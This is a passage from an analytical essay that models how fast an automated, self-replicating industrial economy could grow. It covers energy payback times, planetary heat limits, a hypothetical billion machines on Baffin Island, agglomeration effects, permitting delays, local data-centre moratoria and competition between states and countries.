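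The ten days exclude the energy needed to build the factories that make all this. Normally that is a minor item, because a factory spreads it over decades of output. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, the average factory has been running for less than three weeks. Adding the factories gives the equation

g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

where g is the growth rate per day, 10.4 is the payback time in days, and 154 measures how much energy is tied up in factories. The solution is g = 0.054 per day, or a doubling every 13 days. With construction delays it becomes 16 days. If the factories needed as much capital as today's do, the system would take 32 days to double before any delays.

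Several parts of the design are unproven. Perovskite cells of this kind have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, but nobody makes them at large scale, and these would have to survive a year outdoors behind very thin protection. The battery catalyst has lasted hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last almost 9,000. Claude estimated the weight of the factories, and the design assumes a transport fleet that ties up about a nineteenth as much energy as today's trucking industry for the same work. Supplying the world's present 18 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts) this way would take 16 million tonnes of copper, less than the world's mines produce in a year. But at 100 TW, the perovskite would need more caesium and iodine than all known reserves contain. Seawater could supply iodine at a higher price, but the caesium shortage would probably require a different perovskite recipe.

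The system's short life is a fairly small drawback. If it has to be replaced every year but generates the energy used to build it in ten days, replacement uses only about 3% of its output. Even if generating that energy took 100 days, that would be much shorter than the 1.6 years in the model.

Still, a power system that doubles in two weeks wouldn't make the whole economy double that fast. If energy cost nothing, the maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because steel, machine tools and other capital would still take time to copy. The doubling time would fall from about seven months to five and a half. In an economy that has given up fossil fuels, better solar technology could raise the rate from 0.48 to between 1 and 1.5, but further improvements would soon add little.

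### The limits of the planet

Sunlight delivers about 200,000 TW to the Earth, roughly 11,000 times as much power as people use. Forethought expects energy to limit the number of robots before raw materials do. It calculates that 5% of this sunlight could run 100 trillion humanoid robots if each used 100 watts, as a human body does. Binder's robots use about a kilowatt each, which would reduce the number to 10 trillion, or more than 1,000 for every person alive. Factories, mines and data centres would need a large share of the same power, so the limit would be lower than that.

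Heat could become a problem sooner. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. At today's rate of about 18 TW, this adds only 0.035 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. A hundredfold increase would add about 3.5 watts, nearly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Such a doubling would eventually warm the planet by around 3°C. All the heat from nuclear power is extra. Solar panels add less if they cover dark ground, which would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway, but dark panels on pale desert sand would still warm the planet.

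The table shows how many doublings separate today's energy use from each of these ceilings, assuming energy use grows as fast as the economy. The last two columns show how long those doublings would take at Binder's main estimate and at the slower solar-and-battery rate. Neither column includes the changeover, whose first doubling alone would take several years.

| Ceiling | Power (TW) | Doublings from today | Years at 14 months per doubling | Years at 21 months |
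|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the planet as much as doubling carbon dioxide | 1,900 | 6.7 | 8 | 12 |
| Binder's light panels cover all land | 6,000 | 8.4 | 10 | 15 |
| People use 5% of all sunlight | 10,000 | 9.1 | 11 | 16 |
| People use all sunlight | 200,000 | 13.4 | 16 | 24 |

Nobody would cover all land with solar panels. If panels covered a tenth of it, the economy would reach that limit about three doublings sooner. Growth at these rates could therefore last for five to nine doublings on Earth, making the economy 30 to 500 times its present size. After that, it would have to grow more slowly, use much less energy per unit of output, or expand into space.

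## Does it matter where the machines are?

The Earth has plenty of land for factories and solar panels, but much of it is empty, and somebody would have to bring in power, parts and transport before a factory there could make anything.

### A billion machines on Baffin Island

The plan in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* is a good test of whether location matters, because Feynman deliberately chose some of the emptiest land there is. Baffin Island is bigger than California but has only about 15,000 people. Excluding places of great beauty or local economic importance, Feynman counts 400,000 square kilometres, enough for more than a billion Autofacs. The sheds would cover a quarter of one per cent of this area, so the number of Autofacs is limited by the spacing of the windmills that power them.

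A billion Autofacs drawing 3 kW each need 3 TW, or 7.5 watts for every square metre of the site. Large wind farms usually deliver less than 3 watts per square metre. At 2 watts per square metre, wind farms across the site could run about 270 million Autofacs, and fewer if the steel mills share the power. The shortfall is large, but it amounts to only about two doublings, or ten weeks of growth.

The island's one iron mine gives a better idea of what is missing. *Baffinland enters CCAA as arctic fuel window raises stakes for Nunavut mine* (Kovacevic, 2026) reports that its ore averages above 67% iron, among the richest in the world. Trucks carry the ore 100 km to the mine's only port, where ships generally call from mid-July to mid-October. All the fuel arrives by sea in the same months, with no workable fallback if a delivery fails. In May 2026 the owners obtained court protection from their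 creditors, with about $100 million of fuel and supplies still to buy for the coming season. In August they were asking the court to approve a contract with the investment bank Morgan Stanley (FTI Consulting, 2026).

The table compares what a billion Autofacs need with what the island has now. The last two rows assume that the machines have stopped copying themselves and make steel goods full time.

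| Need | Amount for a billion Autofacs | On the island now |
|---|---|---|
| Starter packs | 1 million tonnes in total | None |
| Lubricant and cutting fluid | 3.6 million tonnes in total | None |
| Electricity | 3 TW | Imported diesel at the mine, and wind for perhaps 0.8 TW |
| Iron ore of the mine's quality | 860 million tonnes a year | 4.2 million tonnes a year |
| Shipping for finished goods | 520 million tonnes a year | 4.2 million tonnes a year |

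Deliveries would probably run short first. Suppose the first Autofac lands in mid-July and the number of machines doubles every five weeks. There would be 11 million when the shipping season ends in the third autumn, and a billion the following May, before the ships return. The autumn ships would therefore have to bring almost a billion starter packs, or about 90 for every machine already on the island.

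The weight is manageable, since the packs and lubricant together weigh about as much as the ore the mine ships in a season, but the timing is much harder because the pack makers would have to finish the last packs seven months early. Planes could bring packs in winter, but by the end the Autofacs would use 15,000 tonnes of them a day, which would take 150 flights carrying 100 tonnes each. Icebreakers might extend the shipping season, although the mine's permits don't currently allow year-round shipping through its port.

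Exports would be the next problem. The mine's present shipping limit equals the output of eight million Autofacs, less than 1% of the planned number. Some of the jobs Feynman has in mind, such as taking carbon dioxide out of the air and freezing seawater into glaciers, need no exports. But to supply the rest of the world, the machines would need more port capacity than the Arctic has ever had. The billion tonnes of rich ore found at the mine so far would be gone in 14 months, but iron would last longer than the table suggests because Feynman plans to extract it from ordinary rock as well.

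### What distance costs

Binder's thin solar panels, described in the previous section, show how distance slows copying. If the power is used where it is generated, the system with batteries takes 4.3 days to supply as much energy as was used to build it. With a 100 km power line this takes 4.8 days, with 1,000 km 10.4 days, and with 3,000 km 28 days. At 3,000 km, wires, pylons and converters account for more than four-fifths of the energy used to build the system. The line also loses more power at that distance, so each watt delivered requires almost 50% more panels.

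Moving materials takes much less energy than making them. Binder assumes 0.3 MJ to move a tonne one kilometre, roughly what a train uses. Taking a kilogram of steel 3,000 km therefore uses 0.9 MJ, while making it uses about 13 MJ. It makes more sense to put steelworks and smelters beside the solar panels and ship the metal than to send the power to distant steelworks.

But transport also takes time. If transit were instant, the energy used to make the system with a 1,000 km line would be committed an average of only 2.4 days before the system starts work. Most materials go through two or three deliveries between the mine and the solar field, so a five-day delay at each adds 10 to 15 days. By the lag formula, this lengthens the doubling time from about 9 days to about 15, leaving out the energy needed to build the factories. With the factories included, Binder finds doubling times between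 about ten days and a month, even when every link takes twelve days.

Slow trains in an ordinary industrial region would hardly matter in an economy growing at Binder's main estimate of 0.59 per year, where committing materials 12 days earlier is like needing 2% more of them. Baffin Island's closed season would still matter at that rate, because committing materials nine months earlier to get through the Arctic winter is like needing 56% more.

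### Would better machines make production local?

Hanson argues in the 2008 essay *Whither Manufacturing?* that where it pays to make something has always been a trade-off. Big plants are often cheaper to run, especially near their main inputs, but small ones near customers save on transport, deliver sooner and can offer more variety. So even if a small workshop can make almost anything, it doesn't follow that every town should have one or that long-distance trade in goods should shrink. Hanson thinks people expected manufacturing to spread out this way because computers had moved from central machine rooms to desks.

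For bulk materials, Hanson cites a rough rule that cost rises with the two-thirds power of output. A tank's capacity depends on its volume, while the cost of building it depends more on its surface. A plant eight times as large therefore costs four times as much, which halves the cost per tonne. But it has to serve an area eight times as large, so the average delivery is 2.8 times as long.

| Size of plant | Production cost per tonne | Delivery cost per tonne | Total |
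|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $10 | $110 |
| 8 | $50 | $28 | $78 |
| 64 | $25 | $80 | $105 |

The best size is about ten. If robots halve the cost of production but not of delivery, the best size falls to about four, and production becomes more local. If driverless trucks halve the cost of delivery too, it goes back to ten. So better machines make production more local only if they cut the cost of production by a larger fraction than the cost of delivery.

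Hanson's *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* also separates local production from fast self-replication, which people often confuse. Production in or near the home needs very versatile plants that diagnose and repair their own faults almost without help. That a plant can copy itself in much less than a year is a further assumption. Even with local plants, people would pay for energy, inputs, waste disposal and the use of the plant. The Baffin Island plan has tiny, versatile machines but, contrary to the usual picture, would put a billion of them on one island and ship goods to everyone else.

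In *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (2026), Fang, Tao and Li, who are affiliated with a robotics company, expect robots to have a much larger effect. They point out that clothing factories are in Bangladesh mainly because sewing needs cheap, skilled labor. A factory that automates 70% of its tasks still needs workers nearby, and parking and break rooms for them. Once robots can do nearly everything, the factory can move to its customers, or to a place that suits machines, with a dry, sunny climate and steady temperatures.

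How far people can be from the machines depends heavily on reliability. On a line with 50 stations that each work 99% of the time, only about 60% of production cycles finish without a fault, so somebody has to stay close by. At 99.99% per station, more than 99% of cycles succeed and people can supervise from far away. Fang and colleagues also expect small batches to become profitable. The smallest worthwhile batch is the cost of setting up production divided by the profit on each unit. If setting up costs $100,000 and each unit earns $10, the factory has to make 10,000 units. If versatile robots remove the need for $90,000 of retooling, 1,000 units are enough.

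This is persuasive for clothes, furniture and custom metal parts. It is much weaker for steel, because versatile robots don't stop small furnaces from losing heat. The paper's strongest argument is about labour. Almost 1,100 of the Baffin mine's roughly 1,200 employees are based at the mine. A robot workforce would remove the cost of housing and feeding them there, but fuel ships still wouldn't come in winter.

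### How much do factories gain from their neighbours?

The survey *Economic Geography* describes models in which factories can cluster even on uniform land, because large-scale production is cheaper and transport costs money. Suppliers want to be near their customers, which attracts more customers and then more suppliers.

The gain from being near other factories is hard to measure because companies choose places that were already promising. *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti, 2010) got around this by comparing American counties that won a large new factory with the runners-up, where productivity had been following a similar trend. Five years after the new factory opened, existing factories in the winning counties were 12% more productive than those in the losing ones. The gain was larger for factories whose workers and technology were similar to the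 new factory's. The 2008 version of the paper (Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti, 2008) reports that labour costs also rose, so profits rose by less than productivity.

Studies of cities point to modest gains too. *Staged Entry* (2025), a paper on how firms enter markets, takes reference values of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08 from that research. If these are the elasticities of productivity with respect to density, doubling the density of an area raises productivity by 2% to 6%. Some of the advantage of dense places could come from tougher competition that drives out weak firms, which wouldn't make a factory that moved there more productive. But Morozov (2026), in *Is Productivity Advantage of Cities Really Down To Shift, Dilation, and Truncation?*, finds that in Spain the benefits of being close together may explain the whole advantage.

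A 12% gain across an automated economy would raise Binder's growth rate from 0.59 to about 0.66 per year and shorten the doubling time by about a month and a half. Robots might gain less than people from being close together, since software can share a new technique with every factory at once and a robot doesn't need to live near its job. They would still gain from having suppliers nearby. The American comparisons cover only counties that were good enough for a large company to consider, unlike the interior of Baffin Island. None of these studies measures the cost of building somewhere with no suppliers, roads or power.

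### Good sites as a fixed input

Suppose that the number of good sites can't grow. A simple production function for this is

Y = K^(1−b) × Z^b

where K is the stock of machines, Z is the fixed supply of good sites, and b measures how much output depends on them. With b = 0 this is the AK model. With any larger b, diminishing returns come back, as in Samuel Hammond's objection to that model. If society reinvests a constant share of output and nothing wears out, the growth rate of the machines falls in proportion to K^(−b).

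| Increase in machines | Growth rate if b = 0.05 | Growth rate if b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 89% of its starting value | 63% |
| 1,000-fold | 71% | 25% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 50% | 6% |

With an initial growth rate of 0.59 per year, a thousandfold increase takes 12 years if sites don't matter, 14 years if b is 0.05, and 25 years if b is 0.2.

In a competitive market, b is also the share of income that goes to the owners of the sites. Trammell and Korinek report that owners of natural resources receive less than 5% of income and that this share is not rising noticeably. The figure is only a rough guide to b, because ore and oil are not the same as good locations, but it makes the middle column more plausible than the last one.

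A fixed input also changes long-run growth. In Trammell and Korinek's version of the model, growth eventually settles at the rate of technological progress divided by b. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth settles at 20% a year when b is 0.05 and 5% when b is 0.2. This result assumes that the elasticity of substitution between sites and everything else is one. If it is below one, the fixed supply of sites eventually stops growth unless technology makes each site more productive, and nearly all income goes to the sites' owners.

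Those owners would do very well long before that. If b is 0.05, a thousandfold increase in machines raises output about 700-fold, and rents rise by the same factor because the owners still receive 5% of output. Companies would bid for land with a port and a power connection until most of the extra profit went to the landowner or to a government that taxed the land. In the American counties, workers got some of the gain from the new factory through higher pay. In a fully automated economy, landowners would probably get that part too. Rent only moves income from one owner to another, so it doesn't slow growth by itself, but growth does slow if landowners spend money that machine owners would have reinvested.

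A new railway or power line can create more good sites, though, so the supply isn't fixed. Progressive Railroading's *New arctic region railway, port will help Canadian iron-ore mine ramp up* (2026) describes a plan to connect the Baffin mine to a new deepwater port. The railway needs 93 miles of track, 42 bridges and two tunnels, and the company expects it to raise output from 4.2 to 22 million tons a year in about four years. Kovacevic puts the cost at $4 billion or more, and the company has no committed funding.

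That comes to about $225 for each extra tonne of yearly capacity. At that price, enough railways and ports to export everything a billion Autofacs could make would cost about $120 billion, or $120 per Autofac. This is affordable if the machines are worth even roughly what Feynman hopes.

The four-year wait is a bigger difficulty. As with slow mines, builders would have to start far more railways and ports than they finish, almost eleven times as many at a growth rate of 0.59 per year. Robot crews could shorten the wait, but they can't start without permission. Baffinland spent more than $1 billion between 2017 and 2022 in anticipation of a different railway, which the Canadian government then rejected.

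## How far could zoning and permits slow growth?

A government can refuse a project outright, as happened with Baffinland's first railway plan. It can also make every project wait, or limit how many go ahead each year. These rules have very different effects in an economy that keeps doubling.

Suppose a country has 1,000 automated factories, and their number would double every year if nobody intervened.

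| Rule | Factories after 4 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16,000 | 1.02 million | 1.05 billion |
| Delay: every new factory waits two years for a permit | 4,000 | 32,000 | 1.02 million |
| Quota: at most 1,000 new factories a year | 5,000 | 11,000 | 21,000 |
| Ban: no new factories | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With the delay, the number of factories doubles every two years instead of every year, but growth remains exponential. The quota makes growth linear. It slows growth less than the delay at first, but after ten years the 1,000 new factories add only 9% to the total, and after twenty years less than 5%.

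If most emissions come from making steel and cement for new factories, a limit on emissions restricts how many factories builders can add each year, and growth becomes linear. If most come from running the factories, the limit restricts how many can operate at once, and growth stops when the country reaches that number. Cleaner technology loosens the restriction in either case. If emissions per factory halved every five years, the number of factories could still double every five years.

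### What a permit delay costs

Feynman's workshop makes 10.4 copies a year. If each new copy has to wait two years for approval before it starts work, the lag formula becomes

g × e^(2g) = 10.4

With a two-year wait for permits, the number of workshops grows at a rate of 1.12 per year, doubling every seven and a half months instead of every five weeks. The doubling time is still much shorter than the wait because workshops that have permits keep building, and each makes about 21 copies while its first copy waits. With a five-year wait, the number of workshops doubles about every 14 months.

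Binder's main estimate of 0.59 per year allows about a year for construction but hardly any time for permits. The faster estimates, 0.88 and above, assume that AI eliminates regulatory delays. The next table shows roughly how the doubling times, in months, change if those delays remain. In the three rows based on Binder's estimates, the delays apply only to buildings and other structures, which make up half of all capital.

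| | No wait | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman's workshops | 1.2 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 14 |
| Binder's main estimate (0.59 per year) | 14 | 18 | 22 | 32 |
| Without offices and other things only people need (0.88) | 9 | 13 | 17 | 27 |
| Binder's highest estimate (1.84) | 4.5 | 8 | 12 | 20 |

These figures slightly overstate the slowdown. For a one-year lag on structures, the same shortcut gives a growth rate of 0.57, while Binder's full calculation gives 0.60.

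Long waits for permits, like slow construction, reduce the benefit of better production methods. With no wait for permits, the economy in the bottom row doubles three times as fast as the one in Binder's main estimate. With a five-year wait, it doubles only 1.6 times as fast. The same wait would slow growth in Binder's main estimate to about 30% a year, the rate that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive.

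### Applying early and approving in batches

The table is calculated as if machines or materials sit idle during the wait for a permit. A finished workshop would sit idle without one, but most developers apply before they order any steel. If they apply early enough, the permit arrives when the materials do, and the wait slows growth very little.

As with slow mines, though, they would have to apply for more sites than they need when they apply. With a two-year wait, an economy growing at 0.59 per year would need 3.3 applications for every project that starts, which is manageable. Feynman's workshops would grow 1.8 million-fold in the same two years, so nobody could file enough separate applications.

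Approving sites in batches would solve most of this problem. Suppose one permit covers enough sites for the workshops to double ten times, a thousandfold increase that takes 50 weeks. Even if their owners apply for the next permit only when every site is full, and the workshops make no copies during the two-year wait, the ten doublings take 154 weeks, or about 15 weeks each. When each workshop waits separately, a doubling takes 32 weeks. If the owners apply two years before the sites fill up, they don't have to wait. On Baffin Island, a single permit could cover all one billion Autofacs.

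The United States already approves some classes of projects all at once, for example through nationwide permits under the Clean Water Act. According to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), a law signed in December 2026 extended the term of these permits from five years to ten. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, the economy would grow 19-fold in five years and 365-fold in ten.

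Officials might refuse to approve a million workshops in advance because they would have to judge the combined effect of all of them before most exist. The noise, traffic and waste from one workshop may be trivial, but officials might reasonably want to stop and check after the first thousand. Brief checks would do little to slow growth if building continued during them.

### How long do approvals take now?

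For large American projects that need federal approval, the slowest environmental review is usually a full impact statement. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) reports a median of 2.2 years for statements finished in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019. The White House now cites an average of 4.5 years for an energy project, which matches the Council's average for all projects from 2010 to 2018, measured up to the final decision. For 2021 to 2024, the average was 3.8 years and the median was 2.5.

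A few extremely long reviews raise the averages. Of the 1,903 statements finished between 2010 and 2024, agencies completed 118 within a year, while 15 took between 13 and 14 years. These delays slow growth less than the average suggests, because the sites approved early account for most of the growth. If half of Feynman's workshops waited one year and half waited three, the number would double every six months, compared with every seven and a half months if all of them waited two years. This holds only if one site can replace another, and a machine shop approved quickly can't replace a copper mine that is still waiting for its permit.

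About 99% of federal environmental reviews are shorter than a full impact statement. The Department of Transportation took an average of 9.6 months to complete an environmental assessment, the intermediate kind of review, counting only those it started and finished between 2021 and 2023. The Council's figures don't separate factories or power lines from other projects, and many factories need only state and local permits.

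Connecting a power station to the grid takes longer. The American Public Power Association, summarising data from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reports that the median wait for a connection agreement in 2025 was well over three years. Reaching commercial operation took more than five years in the regions with data. Developers withdrew 75% of the capacity for which they requested connections between 2000 and 2020, and only 13% of it was operating by the end of 2025.

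Here is how much applying ahead these waits would require if the economy grew at 0.59 per year.

| Step | Time it takes now | Projects started for each one finished |
|---|---|---|
| Building Tesla's Shanghai factory | 168 days | 1.3 |
| Environmental assessment for a transport project | 9.6 months | 1.6 |
| Full environmental impact statement | 2.2 years | 3.7 |
| Connecting a power station to the grid | 5 years | 19 |

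If only 13% of connection requests succeed, developers would have to file almost eight for each power station they finish. The number of requests that grid operators study would also have to double every 14 months. If operators could study only a fixed number a year, the queue would in effect cap how many power stations could connect. Recent developments are a little more encouraging. The queue shrank by 10% in 2025, four grid operators signed agreements for record amounts of capacity, and many operators are adopting AI to speed up their studies. Factories could avoid the queue by generating their own power on site, but they would still need permission to build the generators.

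Tesla's Shanghai factory was built in 168 days, while a full impact statement now takes 2.2 years, almost five times as long. A company that waited 2.2 years for permission and then built as quickly as Tesla would spend more than four-fifths of the time waiting. Robots that halved the construction time would shorten the whole project by less than a tenth. But 168 days is only the construction time for one factory, so it doesn't show how quickly a whole Chinese supply chain could get its permits.

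### Lawsuits and the new American law

A lawsuit can be worse than a slow permit because it may stop a project after the builder has committed money and materials. Joule Post cites research by Resources for the Future which found that nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects that completed full impact statements faced court challenges. The challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 for the others. A Breakthrough Institute study found that lawsuits delayed energy projects by an average of 3.9 years, even though government agencies won 71% of the cases. That study covered only cases that reached federal appeals courts, and those cases are probably slower than most.

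The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, signed in December 2026, cuts the time limit for suing over a federal environmental review from as long as six years to 150 days. A court that finds a flaw can now only send the review back for correction, and building may continue in the meantime. This would make a large difference in a fast-growing economy, where halting a half-built factory is especially expensive. The law also gives the federal government more power to approve large transmission lines (Geman, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, 2026). *How the Permitting Deal Works* (Institute for Progress, 2026), a guide to the bill before it passed, also covers grid connections and facilities that support mines.

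It is too early to measure the law's effect, because federal agencies have until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures. The law also does not affect most local decisions. Data centres typically don't need federal permits, so states, counties and towns still decide where companies can build them.

### Local opposition to data centres

Local governments have recently become much less willing to approve data centres. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that more than 300 local moratoria on data centres were in force across 45 states by early November 2026. A moratorium is a temporary ban, often meant to give officials time to write rules. Researchers at a lab affiliated with the University of Virginia counted 73 new moratoria in June, 66 in July, 57 in August and 28 in September.

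In July, New York's governor ordered the first statewide data centre pause, which can last up to a year and covers sites drawing 50 megawatts or more, according to Jackson and Bernard (2026) in *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*. Aton (2026) reported in August, in *Coming to a county near you*, that other governors and state lawmakers were hesitant to follow.

Voters oppose data centres at least as much as their officials do. In a March 2026 Gallup poll, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area, 48% strongly. In November, voters approved 33 of 34 local measures to restrict data centres and rejected all 13 measures in favour of them, which won an average of 20% of the vote.

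Most of the moratoria are temporary, and one year is the most common length. A single one-year pause would not lower the growth rate afterwards. At 0.59 per year, a place that paused would still double every 14 months, but it would always be about 45% smaller than if it had never paused. The loss would be much greater if the pauses never ended. Local governments have extended at least 25 of the moratoria. Edmond, Oklahoma, for example, has extended its pause to June 2027 (Greenwood 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Two communities in Kansas have voted for outright bans.

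Data centres would make up only 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so restricting them alone would not necessarily hold back factories. But people object to data centres mainly because of their electricity and water use, higher utility bills, pollution and noise, and they would have the same complaints about many factories and power stations. The Kansas prohibitions already cover some battery storage. Several towns paused data centres before anyone had proposed one, so towns could also resist robot factories before the first one is built.

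Builders would have a strong reason to seek local support. When capital can grow at 0.59 per year, leaving $100 million idle for a year means giving up a gain of about $80 million. A company could therefore offer its neighbours cheap electricity or a share of the profits and still gain by building sooner. Some communities seem open to bargaining. Voters in Perry, Ohio, demanded financial guarantees from data-centre companies in return for tax incentives, rather than banning data centres. But money may not persuade people who dislike the noise or don't want their town to change.

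### Could regulation prevent explosive growth?

Erdil and Besiroglu consider rules on AI more than rules on buildings. Governments could restrict the largest training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. They could require human supervision of AI in places such as hospitals and courtrooms, which would leave human labour as a bottleneck. They could also use copyright law to keep AI companies from training on certain data. Such rules are easier to enforce while advanced AI needs huge data centres, and a frightening accident could make them popular.

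Erdil and Besiroglu still think it unlikely that regulation would block explosive growth. The rules would have to last for decades and perhaps cover the whole world, even though every government would have a strong economic and military reason to break them. They would also become harder to enforce as AI became cheaper to train. Two estimates suggest that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every 9 months or every 16 months. At those rates, a limit on computing would have to become ten times stricter every two and a half to four and a half years to keep AI at the same level.

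Erdil and Besiroglu's historical example is England's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled machines and blueprints out of the country despite bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers. By the 1840s the policy looked futile, and the government repealed it. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear weapons control more than nuclear power regulation. Weapons control has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it.

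This argument is much stronger for software than for factories. People can copy a program in secret, but they can't build a steel mill without the local planning office noticing. England's failure to stop machines from leaving the country doesn't show that a town would fail to keep them out. For mines, power lines and factories, nuclear power may be the better comparison. So even if regulation can't keep the necessary AI from spreading, it could still limit how quickly people build with it.

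Hanson's book *The Age of Em* imagines an economy that is run by computer emulations of human brains and doubles every month. In a 2016 review on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that "something as simple as zoning" could prevent such growth, and said he would be amazed if the emulations even doubled the world's growth rate.

Caplan is right that permits would prevent monthly doubling. If all new capital had to wait six months for approval, an economy that would otherwise double every month would take more than three months to double. But delays alone could hardly keep growth as low as Caplan expects. Every new building would have to wait almost 50 years for approval to hold Binder's economy to 6% a year, about twice today's world growth rate. Only quotas, bans or some other bottleneck could plausibly slow it that much.

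Caplan also anticipates Hanson's likely reply, that growth would begin in whichever country had the friendliest rules. Caplan argues that even the friendliest countries have plenty of rules, especially for technologies that threaten those in power. But a country could grow fast without abolishing its rules. If it approved every building within six months, Binder's economy could still double there about every 16 months.

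## Would growth move to wherever it is allowed?

If some countries approve factories quickly, strict rules elsewhere might only change where the growth happens. Binder argues that this makes an industrial explosion very hard to stop. An automated economy needs no local workforce, so companies could build it in many places. Countries that hosted it would become far richer and better armed within a few years. Preventing the explosion would require every government to refuse for as long as the technology existed, and Binder thinks at least one would agree. Countries that had refused would then have to change their rules or fall behind.

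How well this argument works depends on how far a company has to move. If one town turns it away, it can try the next town, where the same national laws apply. In another state, it would have to deal with different taxes and power companies. Another country may be unable to get the chips and machines the company needs.

### How many places could host it?

Binder notes that many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base. Land for generating power is scarcer. The table shows how much power a country could get by covering a tenth of its land with Binder's thin solar panels, at 40 watts per square metre.

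| Country | Area (square km) | Power (TW) | Compared with the world's present 18 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 730 | 0.003 | 0.02% |
| United Arab Emirates | 84,000 | 0.34 | 2% |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.15 million | 8.6 | 48% |
| Australia | 7.7 million | 31 | 170% |

Small countries could import fuel or build reactors, but they couldn't become the world's main industrial base on their own sunlight. About 30 countries have more than a million square kilometres of land, though some are cold or cloudy. So fewer governments would have to refuse than Binder's argument suggests, but many still would.

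Growth might also begin where the factories already are rather than where the rules are loosest. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) predicts that most manufacturing will happen outside the United States even if American companies lead in AI, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. For example, American AI systems might direct workers in German factories to build the first advanced robots.

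### Competition between towns

A company usually needs only one town to say yes. If suitable towns decided independently and each had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that they all refused would be 12% with 20 towns and 0.5% with 50. But towns influence each other, because once people in one town have stopped a project, their neighbours know that it can be done. *'Sea change' in data center sentiment poses test for developers* (Hallas, 2026) reports that American states competed to attract data centres a decade ago, and that local opposition is now driving developers back.

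Even if most towns refused permanently, growth might not slow for years. Suppose 90% of the suitable land is off limits. The economy then fills the available land 3.3 doublings sooner, or about four years if it grows at Binder's main estimate of 0.59 per year. Until then it can grow at full speed, as long as the remaining sites are as good as the ones off limits.

Chinese local governments are also competing for data centres. *Energy will decide the AI race* (The Guardian Nigeria) reports that they subsidise electricity for data centres in their areas to offset the higher cost of using Chinese chips. This local competition supports a national policy. In the United States, the national government and local voters often want different things. *Trump wants communities to embrace data centers, but opposition is growing* (St. George, 2026) describes President Trump urging communities in August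 2026 to accept data centres for the jobs and tax revenue, while governors moved to rein in new projects.

### Competition between American states

American states have competed for data centres mainly by offering tax incentives. In September 2026, 36 of the 50 states had them, according to *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026). But *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) reports that several states were already repealing or changing their sales tax exemptions, which could raise the cost of new projects by 7% or more.

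In a fast-growing economy, such tax breaks would matter much less than speed. If capital could grow at 0.59 per year, paying 7% more for a project would cost an investor as much as a six-week delay. At an ordinary return of 10% a year, it would cost as much as an eight-month delay.

Delays in getting electricity are already much longer than that. *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers* (Gibbs, 2026) cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research that found new grid connections commonly take four to seven years where capacity is limited. Developers increasingly choose sites by how soon they can get power. In September 2026 they were proposing 32.2 gigawatts of data centres in Pennsylvania, which had only 1.5 gigawatts in operation, 30.2 gigawatts in Texas and 24.9 in Virginia. Many of these projects may never go ahead.

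Binder predicts that if one state bans robots, the investment will move next door and the permissive state will collect the profits. Data centres in Indiana offer an early test. The governors or governors-elect of all four neighbouring states, and of nearby Wisconsin, have paused their sales tax exemptions for data centres or supported cutting them back, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *As neighboring states sour on data centers, will Indiana cash in?*. Indiana may well gain from this, but its neighbours don't seem very afraid of losing investment, since they are all moving to cut subsidies at about the same time. Cutting a subsidy is also a much milder step than banning a project.

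Permissive governments can also change their minds. In late 2025 Texas Governor Greg Abbott appeared with Google executives to announce a $40 billion investment and called the state the centre of AI development. Nine months later he said that data-centre companies had "dug their own grave" (Sonnenfeld, Siegel and Henriques, 2026, *Leaders Pivoting on Data Centers Require More Than Roads, Water, and Power*).

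Investors might accept a lot of this risk if growth were fast enough. Suppose capital grows at 0.59 per year in a permissive but unreliable place, and at 0.26 in a safe place where permits take five years. The unreliable place has the higher expected return unless the chance of losing everything there exceeds 28% a year. Few governments are that unreliable, but cautious investors would want a larger margin because one new law could close all their factories in a state at once.

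### How quickly would a cautious country fall behind?

Competition between countries is more serious because it can affect their security. *The AI industrial explosion* imagines two countries of equal size, each able to grow at 0.80 per year if it reinvests everything. One does so, while the other reinvests half of its output and grows at 0.40. After t years, the first country is larger by a factor of

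e^(0.8t) / e^(0.4t) = e^(0.4t)

| Years | Output of the country that reinvests everything (start = 1) | Output of the country that reinvests half | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 55 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 2,981 | 55 | 55 |

No country could consume nothing for ten years, so a real gap would open more slowly.

After ten years, the slower country would produce 55 times as much as at the start and consume half of it. Its people might be content with this if they trusted the faster country. But an automated economy could turn its output into weapons with few workers or soldiers, so a government that feared its rival would be under great pressure to keep up.

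The same arithmetic applies to countries with different rules. If a permissive country has a share h of world output and grows at rate g while the rest of the world grows at rate r, it produces half of the world's output after

ln((1 − h)/h) / (g − r) years

The table shows the result when g is 0.59. It leaves out the first few years, when the permissive country would still be switching to an automated economy.

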